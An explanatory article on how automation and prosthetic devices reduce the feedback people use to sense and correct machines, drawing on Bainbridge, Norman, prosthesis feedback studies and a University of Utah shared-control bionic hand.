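# Human-AI hybrid systems and the loss of human feedback: how augmentation can leave a person unable to sense or correct the machine

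## How people sense and correct a machine that acts for them

A person who picks up a paper cup with a living hand feels it against the fingertips, feels it start to slide if the grip is weak, and tightens the grip without thinking. To pick up the cup with a motorised prosthetic hand, the wearer tenses a muscle. Electrodes pick up the muscle's electrical signal, a controller turns that signal into a speed command, and motors close the fingers. Because no living skin touches the cup, the wearer has to judge whether it is safe by watching the fingers, hearing the motor and feeling some vibration from the mechanism.

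When a machine takes over part of an action, the person gains reach, strength or rest, but may lose the signals that would have shown an error, or the means to correct it. This can happen when an autopilot holds a course, a car keeps its lane, a pump doses insulin, or an AI assistant drafts code. "Human feedback" here means the information that returns to the person and the corrections the person sends back. Developers also use the term for the ratings of AI outputs that they collect to train their models, but that is not the meaning here.

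### The control loop

Norman (1989), in *The "Problem" of Automation*, described the loop in terms of control theory. A system has a desired state and a means of moving towards it, and it compares the desired state with the actual one to adjust further. The goal with the cup is to lift it without spilling or crushing it. The person sends a command through the nerves of the arm or through the electrodes, and the hand acts. The person then senses some of the result, perhaps as pressure on the skin or perhaps only by seeing the cup's wall buckle, compares it with the goal, and changes the next command.

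Engineers call this closed-loop control. The loop is open when nothing sensed along the way changes the next action. *Active sensing as control over sensory acquisition* (Tummala and Hartmann, 2026) gives the example of a robot that drags a touch sensor over a surface along a fixed path, whatever the sensor registers.

Feedback is information about the current state of the machine and the task that reaches the person in time to be used. A correction is a change the person can impose on the machine, including stopping it. Either can fail without the other. For example, someone wearing motorised fingers may see that the fingers are crushing a cup but be unable to open them fast enough. A third concept, control authority, is the share of the final action that the person's command can determine. Tummala and Hartmann discuss people who operate a robot from a distance. An operator who has a camera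 picture but no information about contact forces or slip may keep full authority over the robot but be badly placed to adjust its next movement.

People may still sense well when something else carries out their movements, provided they choose the movements themselves. In one experiment that Tummala and Hartmann recount, people told shapes apart by touch better when they chose the movements and an experimenter moved their hand than when they moved their own hand along a path that someone else had chosen. This does not hold for every task, since in a tactile maze people did worse when they chose their own route.

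### Prediction fills the gaps in sensation

A person who waited to feel a cup slip before tightening their grip would react too late. *Grip Stabilization through Independent Finger Tactile Feedback Control* reports that people take as much as 60 to 80 milliseconds to begin a force response to a slip at the fingertip, and at least 50 to 100 milliseconds to produce a substantial counter-force. By then, an object that is sliding outright has escaped a stable grasp. Sensinger and Dosen (2020), in *A Review of Sensory Feedback in Upper-Limb Prostheses*, put the delay of sensory feedback in general at 50 to 300 milliseconds.

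When people lift an object, their grip force rises with the load, without any lag. *Taxonomy based analysis of force exchanges* credits this observation to Johansson and colleagues and interprets it as a sign of anticipation. The nervous system uses an internal model, a learned expectation of what a command will do, instead of waiting to feel the load. An inverse model finds the command that should produce a desired effect. A forward model uses a copy of the outgoing command (the efference copy) to predict what the person is about to feel.

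People learn these internal models from feedback and revise them quickly. Sensinger and Dosen report that people who lift an object of unexpected weight recalibrate within a few attempts, sometimes after one. During an action, though, the model can substitute for feedback, so a practised person may still perform well without it as long as nothing changes. The loss becomes apparent when the cup is fuller than usual or the motor responds differently, and the person then also lacks the feedback needed to learn the new behaviour.

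Prediction and sensation are both uncertain, and in many experiments people combine them roughly as a statistician would, leaning on whichever is more reliable. Let $x_p$ be the predicted value and $x_s$ the sensed one, with standard deviations $\sigma_p$ and $\sigma_s$. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the best estimate is

$$\hat{x} = \frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_p^2+\sigma_s^2}\,x_p \;+\; \frac{\sigma_p^2}{\sigma_p^2+\sigma_s^2}\,x_s .$$

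Each source's weight is proportional to the inverse of its variance. *Quantification of Head Movement Predictability and Implications for Suppression of Vestibular Input* applies this weighting to head movement, where the two sources are the copy of the motor command and the sense of balance. *Reliability-Based Weighting of Visual and Vestibular Cues in Displacement Estimation* gives the variance of the combined estimate, $\sigma_p^2\sigma_s^2/(\sigma_p^2+\sigma_s^2)$, which is smaller than that of either source alone.

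An illustration with invented numbers shows what is at stake. Someone predicts that a command will produce a grip of 10 newtons (N), with a standard deviation of 2. Touch registers 6 N, with a standard deviation of 1. The variances are 4 and 1, so the prediction gets a weight of 0.2 and the sensation 0.8:

$$\hat{x} = 0.2 \times 10 + 0.8 \times 6 = 6.8 \text{ N}.$$

Without any sensation, $\sigma_s$ is effectively infinite, so the estimate depends entirely on the prediction. The estimate stays at 10 N, and the person does not notice the error.

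Whether that matters depends on how heavy and slippery the cup is. *The role of skin mechanics in contact force variation* states that, to prevent slipping, the load on the contact must stay below the grip force multiplied by the coefficient of friction. If, again for illustration, the load is 4 N and the coefficient is 0.5, the cup needs a grip of more than 8 N. A person who estimates their grip at 6.8 N will tighten it, but one who still believes it is 10 N will leave it unchanged and drop the cup.

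A motorised hand rarely leaves its wearer with no sensation at all. Sensinger and Dosen argue that prosthesis control is closed-loop even without artificial touch, because wearers use incidental feedback, which means useful signals that nobody designed, such as motor noise, vibration and the sight of the hand. In the example, if sight gave the same 6 N with a standard deviation of 4 N, the estimate would be 9.2 N, which is slightly better than 10 N but still too high because it is above 8 N.

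People also control their grip more actively than the arithmetic implies. They normally grip with just over the minimum force needed, and when friction suddenly falls they tighten their grip even though the object has not moved in the hand, as *Grip force control under sudden change of friction* found. When something disrupts their sense of touch, they squeeze much harder to be safe, but according to *High-resolution imaging of skin deformation* they still often drop things.

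### The feeling of being in control

The same comparison between expected and sensed results may explain the sense of agency, the feeling of causing an action and its result. *What Is the Sense of Agency and Why Does it Matter?* (Moore, 2016) describes this explanation, which psychologists call the comparator model. The motor system uses a copy of each command to predict the result. If the prediction matches what the person then senses, they feel that they caused the action; if not, the action feels like something that happened to them. *From action intentions to action effects* suggests that people notice this feeling mainly when an action doesn't go as expected.

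If the comparator model is right, a machine that departs from its user's command should feel wrong to the user, and that feeling would serve as a warning. The warning depends on comparing the predicted result with a sensed one, so it weakens as feedback is lost. *Goals rather than predictions determine the sense of agency* (Schreiner, Neszmélyi and colleagues, 2025) raises doubt about the model itself. Participants aimed a pen at a target on a screen with the arm covered and the cursor invisible, then rated their control from 0 to 100. The experimenters sometimes coloured the target as a hit after a near miss, or as a miss after a hit. The model predicts high ratings whenever the colour matches what really happened, hit or miss. Instead, people felt in control when the target showed a hit, and whether they had really hit it made little or no difference.

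The two experiments had only sixteen participants each and did not directly show whether people had noticed their own errors. Schreiner and colleagues acknowledge that a tendency to take credit for success would produce the same pattern on its own. But they also cite earlier studies in which a computer blocked every keypress that would have moved a dot away from its target. Participants in those studies reported more control over the dot even though they actually had less.

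Automation can also reduce a person's feeling of control. In a flight-simulator experiment that Moore describes, the feeling declined as the level of automation rose. Mueller, Gonzalez-Franco and colleagues (2026), in *Grand Challenges around Designing Computers' Control Over Our Bodies*, say the feeling depends on the timing and predictability of the machine's actions and on their alignment with what the person is doing. A person's report of feeling in control is weak evidence that the machine is doing what they commanded.

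### Bainbridge and Norman on automation

The wearer of a simple motorised hand controls it from moment to moment. In a chemical plant or a cockpit, automatic equipment handles this moment-to-moment control and a person supervises it. The supervisor is "out of the loop" once they no longer follow the process closely enough to intervene well. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of how this happens.

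She starts from the designer who thinks of the operator as unreliable and automates whatever can be automated. The operator is left with the tasks that the designer could not work out how to automate. In practice, these are noticing that something has gone wrong, finding out what, and taking over. Automating the easy, routine work makes these hard tasks harder, because the operator got practice and information from doing it.

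Loss of practice shows first in manual control. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level in a few smooth actions, while an inexperienced one makes it swing around the target. Someone who has only monitored for a long time may have become inexperienced again, with an outdated internal model of the process. Bainbridge adds that such an operator has to wait for feedback instead of acting from prediction, and then cannot easily tell whether the feedback shows a fault in the plant or their own misjudged correction.

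Supervisors can also lack information about the process. Operators who were about to control a plant by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for what the process was doing, but a supervisor in an emergency does not have that time. Constant monitoring cannot make up for this, because studies of vigilance found that even highly motivated people cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Worse, automatic control can counteract a growing fault so well that no trend shows until the fault is beyond control.

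Norman, in a paper due to appear in 1990, accepted all of these analyses but drew the opposite conclusion. He blamed intermediate automation, which was powerful enough to take over routine work but could not handle every abnormality or keep people informed along the way. He compares a captain who hands the aircraft to the autopilot with one who hands it to the first officer. For the captain, both are automation. But a first officer who had to correct more and more would probably mention it, whereas the autopilots of the time compensated without telling the crew.

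He thought it understandable that designers leave such remarks out, because an automatic device does its job just as well without them and nothing seems to be missing when the designer finishes. Having the information available somewhere is also not enough. In two of the aircraft incidents he discusses, the autopilot was turning the control wheel in plain view of the crew.

Bainbridge and Norman both regard silent compensation as dangerous, want automatic equipment to flag unusual effort, and warn that too many alarms confuse people. They differ on what to change. Many of Bainbridge's remedies maintain the operator's skills, through a short period of manual control in each shift or, failing that, regular practice on a simulator. If operators must check the computer's decisions in detail, she wants the computer to use methods and a speed that they can follow, even if this makes it less efficient.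 She does not trust operators to handle failures that unfold within seconds, so she requires a reliable automatic response. If nobody can build one and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable, she thinks nobody should build the plant. Norman would change the machine, either by removing some of the automation or by making it capable enough to keep up a continual, unobtrusive exchange with the crew.

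On Bainbridge's account, good information would not be enough, because a well-informed operator who has not touched the controls for years will still handle them badly. Norman's best evidence that it would be enough is a crash in which automation played no part and a first officer failed to realise that his captain was incapacitated. Both are probably right about different failures. Neither had tested a remedy. Norman conceded that nobody yet knew how to make a machine comment on events as a good colleague does, and that the attempts so far irritated people about as much as they informed them. Bainbridge cites a study in which computer advice made overall performance worse, because the operators made the decisions anyway and then had to check the computer as well.

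People can also receive information in time to correct a machine and still not use it. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output over contrary evidence or one's own judgement. *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot*, in Communications of the ACM, describes pilots who accepted the autopilot's output without checking it, or who failed to act unless it alerted them, and reports the same tendency among people who work with AI systems. In terms of the weighting formula, which is only an analogy here, the person gives the machine's output more weight than its reliability justifies. Adding another display may do little if the person can already see the contrary evidence.

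### Four questions for each case

The same four questions apply to prosthetic hands, cockpits, cars, insulin pumps and AI assistants, even though these systems differ in almost every technical respect.

1. What did the person stop sensing? Incidental signals count here as much as designed ones, and people often miss them only once they are gone.
2. What could the person still correct, and how fast? A stop button is worth little if the harm is complete before a hand can reach it.
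3. Did the person know that the machine was acting? Someone who mistakes the machine's contribution for their own has no reason to check it.
4. Which remedy did anyone try, and with what result? More feedback, more practice, more authority for the person and more capable automation are different remedies, and success with one is no evidence for the others.

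## Prosthetic hands and the missing sense of touch

A person who wants an artificial hand that can grasp usually gets one of two devices. A body-powered prosthesis uses a cable to transmit the wearer's shoulder movement to a hook or hand. A myoelectric prosthesis is motorised, and the wearer controls it with signals from muscles in the remaining part of the arm. Engdahl, Gonzalez and colleagues (2024) note in *Perspectives on the comparative benefits of body-powered and myoelectric upper limb prostheses* that some American insurers regard the myoelectric hand as more advanced and pay for it only if the body-powered one has proved inadequate. However, the body-powered device gives its wearer more feedback, even though it is simpler.

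### The cable and the motor

A person with a body-powered prosthesis wears a harness that loops around the opposite shoulder. A Bowden cable, the kind used in bicycle brakes, connects the harness to the hook. In *Learning to use a body-powered prosthesis*, Huinink, Bouwsema and colleagues (2016) used a hook that closes when the wearer pulls the cable by moving the shoulders or upper arm. A spring reopens the hook when the pull stops. In other hooks, the pull opens the hook and the spring closes it.

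Because the cable is a mechanical link, it works in both directions. The shoulder's position corresponds to how far the hook is open, and when a pull-to-close hook meets something solid, the wearer feels the tension rise at the harness. Sensinger and Dosen compare this with a car's steering wheel, which passes resistance on to the driver's hands. Simpson, who studied such controls in the 1960s and 1970s, called the effect extended physiological proprioception. Proprioception is the sense of where one's limbs are and how hard they are working, and the cable extends this sense from the shoulder to the hook.

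Feedback through the cable of a prosthetic hook is a poor substitute for touch. If a spring closes the hook, the spring also sets the grip force, and a wearer who has let the cable go slack feels little of that force. Engdahl and colleagues say that the cable gives the wearer feedback about position, but about force only in some cases. Huinink and colleagues call the feedback limited. In their experiment, able-bodied beginners practised with a pull-to-close hook over two weeks and became faster, but their control of grip force improved only a little.

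A simple myoelectric hand has electrodes in its socket, the sleeve that fits over the end of the arm. The wearer usually closes the hand by tensing the muscles that bend the wrist, and opens it by tensing the muscles that extend the wrist (Fricano, Viva and colleagues, *Upper limb prostheses*, 2026). An institute in Moscow began producing such hands commercially in 1957. Newer models have separately motorised fingers and offer several grips.

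In this arrangement, signals travel only from the wearer to the hand. The motor bears the load of the object, so a tensed forearm feels the same whether the fingers have closed on a hammer or on air. Current myoelectric hands are also non-backdrivable, which means force on the fingers cannot push the mechanism backwards. Tchimino, Dideriksen and Dosen used a commercial hand of this type, the Michelangelo, in *EMG feedback outperforms force feedback in the presence of prosthesis control disturbance* (2022). Once the hand had gripped something, the wearer could relax completely without changing the grip. This saves effort, but the effort the wearer feels no longer corresponds to the force on the object.

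It also limits how the user can correct a grip. A stronger contraction tightened the Michelangelo's grip after contact, but a weaker one did not loosen it, so someone who had begun to crush a cup would have to open the hand and start again.

The motor lets the wearer grip without a harness, but it also removes the mechanical path that could carry force back to the wearer, leaving only incidental feedback.

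### Whether the cable makes a practical difference

Engdahl and colleagues compared the two devices in a series of studies with nine people who had lost a hand and part of the forearm or were born without them. Three owned both kinds of prosthesis. In one task, participants tried to close the prosthesis to a set width without seeing it. In another, they probed a virtual object and judged whether its stiffness was low, medium or high.

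The cable users made better use of force in both tasks. The myoelectric users judged stiffness at close to chance level when they had only force to guide them. They did slightly better than the cable users when they had only sight, perhaps because they rely on sight all the time.

The advantage shrank in everyday tasks such as pushing a pin into a corkboard or applying deodorant. People usually handled objects more slowly and less smoothly with myoelectric hands, though not in every task, and reaching movements were mostly similar. The researchers found no consistent difference in reaching accuracy or in embodiment, the sense that the prosthesis belongs to the body. Nine people with different devices and histories are too few to rule out a modest difference, but two earlier literature reviews, covering 27 experimental comparisons in total, found no general advantage for either device.

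People don't keep the more informative body-powered device more often, either. Fricano and colleagues cite a review in which average rejection rates among adults were 26% for body-powered prostheses and 23% for electric ones, compared with 45% and 35% among children. Estimates vary widely, and Huinink and colleagues give a range of 16 to 58% for body-powered devices alone.

Lack of sensation is only one reason people give for abandoning a prosthesis, along with weight, discomfort, social stigma and limited function. A hook's appearance and harness may offset the benefit of the feedback its cable provides, and people who prefer hooks may do so for other reasons. Thomas, Ung and colleagues (2019), in *Comparison of vibrotactile and joint-torque feedback in a myoelectric upper-limb prosthesis*, attribute part of the hook's popularity to its natural sensory advantage, whereas Godfrey, Piazza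 and colleagues (2021), in *Usability Assessment of Body Controlled Electric Hand Prostheses*, point to its robustness and reliable control. Rejection rates cannot show which explanation is right.

### Ways of restoring touch

Sensinger and Dosen trace the idea of giving an artificial hand a sense of touch to a 1917 German patent for a mechanism that passed finger pressure on to the wearer through air or mechanical parts. Its inventor thought the lack of touch was one of the main reasons people who had lost an arm preferred to go without an artificial hand. Engineers built many more prototypes in the 1970s and 1980s, but none reached clinical use.

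In today's systems, sensors in the hand measure force or position, but the systems differ in how they pass the reading to the wearer. The gentlest method is vibration. Tchimino and colleagues placed four small vibrating units around the upper arm and divided the signal into five levels. Each of the first four levels switched on a different unit, and the fifth switched on all of them. Most participants could identify more than 90% of the patterns after one short training run. Vibration can convey a few levels, or an event such as the moment of contact, but the wearer has to learn what each pattern means. Prolonged vibration can also become uncomfortable, or the wearer may stop noticing it.

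Electrical stimulation of the skin works similarly, but uses an electrode instead of the vibrating unit. The wearer feels a tingle under the electrode, and a stronger current makes it more intense. *Neural Interfaces for Bidirectional Sensory Restoration in Limb Prostheses* (Battaglia, De Marchis and colleagues, 2026) classes both methods as sensory substitution, because the information arrives through a part of the body unrelated to the missing hand.

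Electrodes implanted in a nerve can produce a sensation that seems to come from the missing hand. In *Hand Control With Invasive Feedback Is Not Impaired by Increased Cognitive Load*, Valle, D'Anna and colleagues (2020) stimulated the ulnar nerve of a woman who had lost her left hand two years earlier. She felt pressure or vibration in the part of the missing hand that this nerve used to serve, and the feeling grew stronger as the current increased. The implant requires surgery, and Chappell, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the physical and psychological effects of combining multimodal feedback*, warn that people could come to depend on a device whose manufacturer may stop supporting it.

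Little of this is on the market. Sensinger and Dosen reported in 2020 that wearers could buy feedback that marks the moments of contact and release, and named Vincent Systems and Psyonic as manufacturers interested in feedback. *EMG feedback improves grasping of compliant objects using a myoelectric prosthesis* lists two commercial systems with a simple feedback interface and describes its value in daily life as unproven. Some people have used bone-anchored arms with implanted electrodes at home for three to seven years. But Battaglia and colleagues, who searched the literature up to June 2026, conclude that most of the newer technologies are still investigational. They found too little evidence that any of them is better than an ordinary myoelectric hand.

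### Why added feedback often changes nothing

Working separately, Sensinger and Dosen built feedback systems for prosthetic hands and tested them with amputees. The amputees succeeded at delicate tasks with the added feedback, then performed equally well without it. Both researchers had entered the field expecting feedback to improve control by making up for the missing sense of touch.

The wider literature is just as inconsistent. Some studies report a clear improvement, others none, and others an improvement only for some people or tasks. Much depends on whether participants can see the hand. Most researchers blocked that view when they compared added feedback with no feedback, and under those conditions the feedback usually helps. Sensinger and Dosen found only one twentieth-century study that showed a clinical improvement over sight alone, a 1989 experiment in which people handled brittle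 objects.

A wearer who can see and hear the hand can already tell a good deal about its grip. The faster a typical myoelectric hand closes, the harder it grips on contact, so closing speed predicts force. In *Psychometric characterization of incidental feedback sources during grasping with a hand prosthesis*, twelve able-bodied people judged that speed very well by sight and sound. In another experiment, described by Sensinger and Dosen, people produced six distinct levels of grip force using only incidental feedback and the feeling in their own muscles. When a screen then showed them the actual force, they improved only modestly, mainly at the high levels. *Myocontrol is closed-loop control* derives a rule for designers from such results: an added force signal needs a resolution finer than about 15% to have a chance of helping.

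The weighting of uncertain sources explains why. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a wearer can judge grip force by eye and ear with a standard deviation of 1 N, and that a vibrating unit conveys the same force with a standard deviation of 3 N. The combined estimate has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{1^2 \times 3^2}{1^2 + 3^2}} \approx 0.95 \text{ N},$$

which is an improvement of about 5%. If poor light raised the first figure from 1 N to 4 N, the same vibrating unit would reduce the uncertainty from 4 N to 2.4 N, an improvement of 40%. A blindfold has the same effect as the poor light, and so an experiment with blindfolds can show that people understand a signal without showing that they need it.

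Delay further reduces the benefit of added feedback. Like natural sensation, added feedback lags by 50 to 300 milliseconds, and a force signal can't begin until the fingers touch something. In a quick grasp, the hand may finish closing before the wearer can respond, so people choose the command in advance from what they have learned about the hand.

Beginners can use added feedback both to correct a grasp and to learn how the prosthetic hand behaves, and as they improve they need it less for correction. But complete beginners may not benefit yet. In one study, people could use the feedback in a delicate task only after they had spent some time learning to control the prosthesis. A single laboratory session may therefore come too early or too late to show a benefit. Practice can also achieve a great deal without touch. Ian Waterman, who lost both touch and proprioception, learned to grasp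 and handle objects again, though only after long and tedious training.

Finally, many tasks do not require a controlled grip. A wearer can pick up a wooden block by closing the hand as hard as it will go. Sensinger and Dosen point out that people can pass several standard clinical tests this way, including the Box and Blocks Test, in which they move blocks from one compartment to another against the clock. Scores on these tests do not depend on grip force, so feedback about force cannot improve them.

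Chappell and colleagues found in a single experiment that feedback helped in some cases but not in others. They built a robotic hand with three movements and an armband with 15 actuators, which pressed on the upper arm to convey the position and force of the hand's motors. Twenty-eight people without limb difference formed four groups. Two groups had continuous control, in which a stronger contraction produced more movement or force, and the other two could only switch preset actions on and off. One group of each kind received feedback from the armband. Ten people with limb difference used continuous control with feedback.

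Feedback from the armband clearly helped in tasks that isolated control. Among people with continuous control, those without feedback had a median position error 54.0% greater when they had to combine two movements, and a median force error 22.3% greater. The four groups did not differ significantly in the Box and Blocks Test or in a second test of everyday actions, though the groups were small and a modest effect could have been missed. Everyone with limb difference had feedback, so the experiment cannot show what feedback added for them.

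A change in design can easily remove incidental feedback. In one experiment, blindfolded participants tried to identify five objects by grasping them, so guessing would have been right 20% of the time. The group with continuous control and the armband averaged 54.9%. People with on-off control and no armband did almost as well, while those with continuous control and no armband did significantly worse on one object, a bleach bottle. Chappell and colleagues suggest that on-off control closed the hand at a constant speed, so people could judge an object's size from the sound of the motor. Continuous control gave people finer command of the fingers but made the sound less consistent, and the armband may only have made up for the lost cue.

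### When added feedback does help

Added feedback helps when it gives the wearer information they can neither predict nor get another way. Sensinger and Dosen drew much the same conclusion from the few studies that found a benefit when participants could fully see the hand. In those studies, the feedback conveyed something people cannot see, such as the strength of the muscle signal, or can hardly see, such as the exact moment of contact.

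Tchimino, Dosen and colleagues tested this by making the hand unpredictable. Twenty able-bodied people moved wooden blocks with the Michelangelo hand, following on-screen instructions to grip each one either delicately or powerfully. Half felt the force of the grip through the vibrating units, and the other half felt the strength of their own muscle signal as the controller received it. Feeling the muscle signal can help because the signal that reaches the controller may differ from what the wearer intended, for instance because an electrode has shifted or the skin is sweaty. The wearer can also feel it while the hand is still closing, in time to change it.

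After participants had practiced extensively, the researchers secretly doubled the strength of the control signal in some trials and cut it by a third in others. In power grasps with the doubled signal, the group with muscle feedback got the force right at the first attempt in 73.3% of trials, against 60% for the group with force feedback. With the weakened signal, the two groups were about equally accurate in power grasps, but the muscle feedback group was faster, with a median time of 2.48 seconds against 3.64. The people with force feedback had to wait for contact, notice that the grip was too weak, and strengthen it step by step.

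For delicate grasps under disturbance, the two kinds of feedback did not differ significantly. Participants said they often noticed the excess, but only after the hand had closed on the block. People who failed at first also needed about the same number of further attempts with either kind, possibly because they could see that the hand was moving unusually fast or slowly. One amputee tried both kinds and mostly did better with muscle feedback. Everyone received one kind or the other, so the experiment shows which was better under disturbance but not how people would have managed with neither.

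Speed is another quantity that people judge poorly by eye. *Wrist speed feedback improves elbow compensation and reaching accuracy* (Earley, Johnson, Sensinger and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which six amputees reached for targets with a virtual arm. Their elbow angle moved one part of the arm, and muscle signals moved the wrist. In one session, headphones played a tone whose pitch rose with the wrist's speed. The average error at the end of a reach was 3.66 cm with the tone and 4.80 cm without it, even though participants could see the arm throughout.

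When the researchers doubled the strength of the muscle signal, however, the tone did not help. The tasks differed, which may explain why this seems to conflict with what Tchimino and colleagues found. In the tone experiment, each reach was supposed to last half a second. With a sensory delay of up to 300 milliseconds, people may not have had time to hear that the wrist was moving too fast and slow it down. The tone may have helped under steady conditions because people could learn from one reach to the next. If so, unpredictable behaviour makes feedback more valuable only when the person has time to act on it.

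A wearer can judge the grip by sight only while watching the hand, and in daily life people often have something else to attend to. Valle and colleagues asked the woman with the implanted electrodes to carry fragile blocks over a low wall. A block counted as broken if she gripped it with more than 1.2 N. She did the task with nerve stimulation, with skin stimulation and with no added feedback. She could see the hand each time, but in some trials she also had to repeat lists of digits.

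Without the memory task, she moved 74.3% of the blocks unbroken with nerve stimulation, 83.3% with skin stimulation and 30.6% with neither, so the implant showed no advantage over an electrode on the skin. When she also had to remember digits, her accuracy did not change significantly with nerve stimulation but fell by 17.3% with skin stimulation. With neither during the memory task, she moved no blocks unbroken and recalled an average of only 3.3 digits, compared with 5.7 at rest. She moved about the same number of blocks in every condition, so a test that only counted blocks would have missed the effect of feedback.

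This is the strongest evidence for nerve electrodes among these experiments, but it comes from one person. She used each kind of feedback on a different day, so practice or tiredness could have contributed. Two of the researchers hold shares in a start-up that sells nerve-controlled limbs. The skin electrode also produced an electrical tingle on the arm, while the implant produced a feeling of pressure or vibration in the missing hand. Valle and colleagues say the implant still needs to be compared with a non-invasive method that produces feelings in the missing hand. If that method worked as well under mental load, the surgery would be hard to justify on these grounds.

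Feedback can also change how a device feels to its user, which is separate from how well they control it. In *MESSPa*, Vimolmongkolporn, Gourmelen and colleagues (2026) worked with an extra robotic arm that a person can wear on the shoulder or operate from a distance. Their shoulder pad tracks the wearer's body movements and makes the arm copy them. Four small balloons in the pad press on the shoulder to indicate which quarter of its workspace the arm is in. Thirteen people used the pad to aim a laser pointer on the arm at printed circles, and the researchers compared them with twelve people from an earlier study who had steered the arm with a keyboard.

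With the arm detached, the people with the pad reported a stronger sense of agency (p = 0.017), but their sense of ownership, the feeling that the arm was part of their body, did not differ significantly (p = 0.734). This fits a suggestion in Sensinger and Dosen's review that agency depends on sensing movement, whereas accepting a device as part of the body depends on touch. The balloons conveyed the arm's position but not contact. However, the pad changed both the feedback and the method of control, and no group had only one of these changes, so the balloons may have contributed nothing to the result. Although the people with the pad felt more in control and were faster than the keyboard users, they were less accurate when aiming was their only task.

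## A bionic hand that shares control with its wearer

The vibrating units, electrodes and balloons described so far all carry information from a device to its user. A designer can instead give the hand a sense of touch and let it adjust its own grip, leaving the wearer's sensation unchanged. At the extreme, the hand grasps by itself, and people tend to dislike such hands. Jacob George, who directs the Utah NeuroRobotics Lab at the University of Utah, explains in Michigan Public's *Amputees often feel disconnected from their bionic hands* (2025) that a robotic hand can outperform its user at a task but feels foreign and out of the user's control. His group therefore built a hand whose movements combine the wearer's command with the machine's.

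### How person and machine divide a grasp

Marshall Trout and colleagues at the University of Utah described the hand in Nature Communications in December 2025. The journal also published the *Peer Review File*, which contains the reviewers' objections and the researchers' replies. The researchers fitted new fingertips to the TASKA hand, a commercial prosthesis with separately motorised fingers. Each fingertip holds a pressure sensor set in silicone and an infrared sensor that detects surfaces up to 1.5 mm away by their reflected light.

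A small neural network reads both sensors and estimates how much further the finger has to move to touch the object. The controller adds this estimate to the finger's current position to get the point of first contact, then moves the finger there. It does this for each finger separately, then holds the target fixed until contact breaks. The machine only brings the finger to a touch with almost no force, and the wearer controls any squeezing.

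One reviewer asked why the hand needed the infrared sensor, since pressure alone can reveal contact. Trout and colleagues replied that the hand closed so fast that the pressure reading often jumped from zero to a large value between samples. A controller that relied on pressure alone would therefore stop the finger too late, whereas the infrared sensor detects an object before contact.

Thirty-two electrodes on the forearm record the wearer's muscle signals. During calibration, the wearer tries to move their real or missing fingers in time with preset movements of the prosthesis, and the researchers use the recordings to fit a modified Kalman filter. A Kalman filter estimates a changing quantity by weighing a prediction against noisy new measurements. This one converts the muscle signals into a commanded position for each of the five digits. When the wearer controls several digits at once,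 the commands become jittery and tiring to produce.

The wearer's command alone positions the fingers until the fingertips detect an object. The machine then brings each finger to the surface, and the wearer's command tightens or loosens the grasp around that point. If a finger touches a small object after 75% of its travel, the full range of the wearer's closing command then covers only the remaining 25%, so the wearer can position the finger four times as finely. Exponential scaling makes control finer still when the wearer's muscle contractions are weak. Finer control helps because a tiny change in a finger's position after contact causes a large change in grip force.

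The hand's sensors give the wearer no new sensation. In the design that Trout and colleagues explained to the reviewers, the pressure readings go to the controller, which uses them to confirm contact, although the Michigan Public report states that the pressure sensors tell the user how firmly the hand is holding. The wearer still depends on incidental feedback, which may become harder to interpret because the fingers now make some movements that the wearer did not command.

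### Why a fixed blend takes authority away

The researchers had first tried a simpler scheme that others had used before them. It averages the two commands in a fixed proportion. If $h$ is the position the human commands, $m$ the machine's target and $\beta$ the human's share, the hand moves to

$$s = \beta h + (1-\beta)\,m .$$

Trout and colleagues give two examples in which the wearer and the machine share control equally ($\beta = 0.5$), on a scale where 1 is fully closed. In the first, the machine's target is 0.5 and the wearer wants 0.6. Solving $0.6 = 0.5h + 0.25$ gives a command of $h = 0.7$, so the wearer has to command more than they want. In the second, the machine's target is 0.8. Even the maximum command of 1 yields only $0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9$, so the wearer cannot close the hand completely.

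This is a loss of control authority, because each unit of command moves the hand by only $\beta$ units. The wearer can reach only a band of positions of width $\beta$, and the location of that band depends on the machine. If commands run from 0 for open to 1 for closed, the wearer in the second example also cannot reach any position below 0.4.

The blend would do little harm if the machine's target always matched what the wearer wanted. In an earlier experiment that Trout and colleagues cite, Dantas and colleagues found that blending improved control of a virtual hand, but they had set the machine's target to the location the person was trying to touch. Fingertip sensors can locate an object's surface, but they can't detect how hard the wearer intends to squeeze it. The machine's target therefore stays at a light touch, and a fixed blend pulls the hand toward it even when the wearer wants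 a firm grip.

The Utah hand avoids this by moving the wearer's range instead of averaging. Leaving out the exponential scaling, its behaviour for closing commands after contact amounts to

$$s = m + (1-m)\,h .$$

With the machine's target at 0.8, a full command now gives $0.8 + 0.2 = 1$, so the wearer can close the hand completely. Each unit of command still moves the finger less than it would in free air, as in the fixed blend, but here the lower sensitivity gives the wearer finer control of the grip around the contact point while still allowing a firm grip.

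### What the Utah tests found

Nature Asia's *Robotics* (2025), a press release from the journal's publisher, lists nine participants with intact limbs and four amputees. All four amputees had lost a hand below the elbow, and two normally used a motorised prosthesis and two a body-powered one. The participants with intact limbs used a pinch grip to carry a sensor-equipped block over a barrier without squeezing too hard, and held a ball with the whole hand. The amputees held a "fragile" object that counted as broken above 15 N. In each task, the researchers compared shared control with control by muscle signals alone.

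Shared control gave people a more precise and more secure grip, and more fingers touched the ball on average. After a reviewer complained that everyday tasks were described only in words, the researchers added a test in which one amputee tried to lift a disposable cup, mime a sip and put the cup back. The cup gave way at about 7 N. The participant succeeded in four of six attempts with shared control. With muscle signals alone, the participant never succeeded, crushing the cup five times and dropping it twice. The Michigan Public report credits all four amputees with this improvement, but the counts are for one person.

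To measure mental load, the researchers had participants press a button whenever they felt a randomly timed vibration. People respond later when the main task demands more attention. With shared control, responses came about 60 milliseconds sooner in the ball task and about 120 milliseconds sooner among the amputees. Two reviewers found this unimpressive. Trout and colleagues replied that in driving research, a change of 50 milliseconds marks a noticeably harder task, and 120 milliseconds is the difference between using a car radio while stopped and while moving.

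The researchers also expressed the gains as reductions in mental burden relative to the range of response times, with 29% for the gain of 60 milliseconds and 24% for the gain of 120. The smaller gain has the larger percentage, so these figures reflect the choice of scale more than the hand's performance. A separate test with six people with intact limbs provides a better comparison. Their average response time was 0.25 seconds with no other task and 0.66 seconds while they moved a very fragile block with a prosthesis under manual control. Judging by that difference, shared control probably removes a noticeable part of the extra load but leaves most of it.

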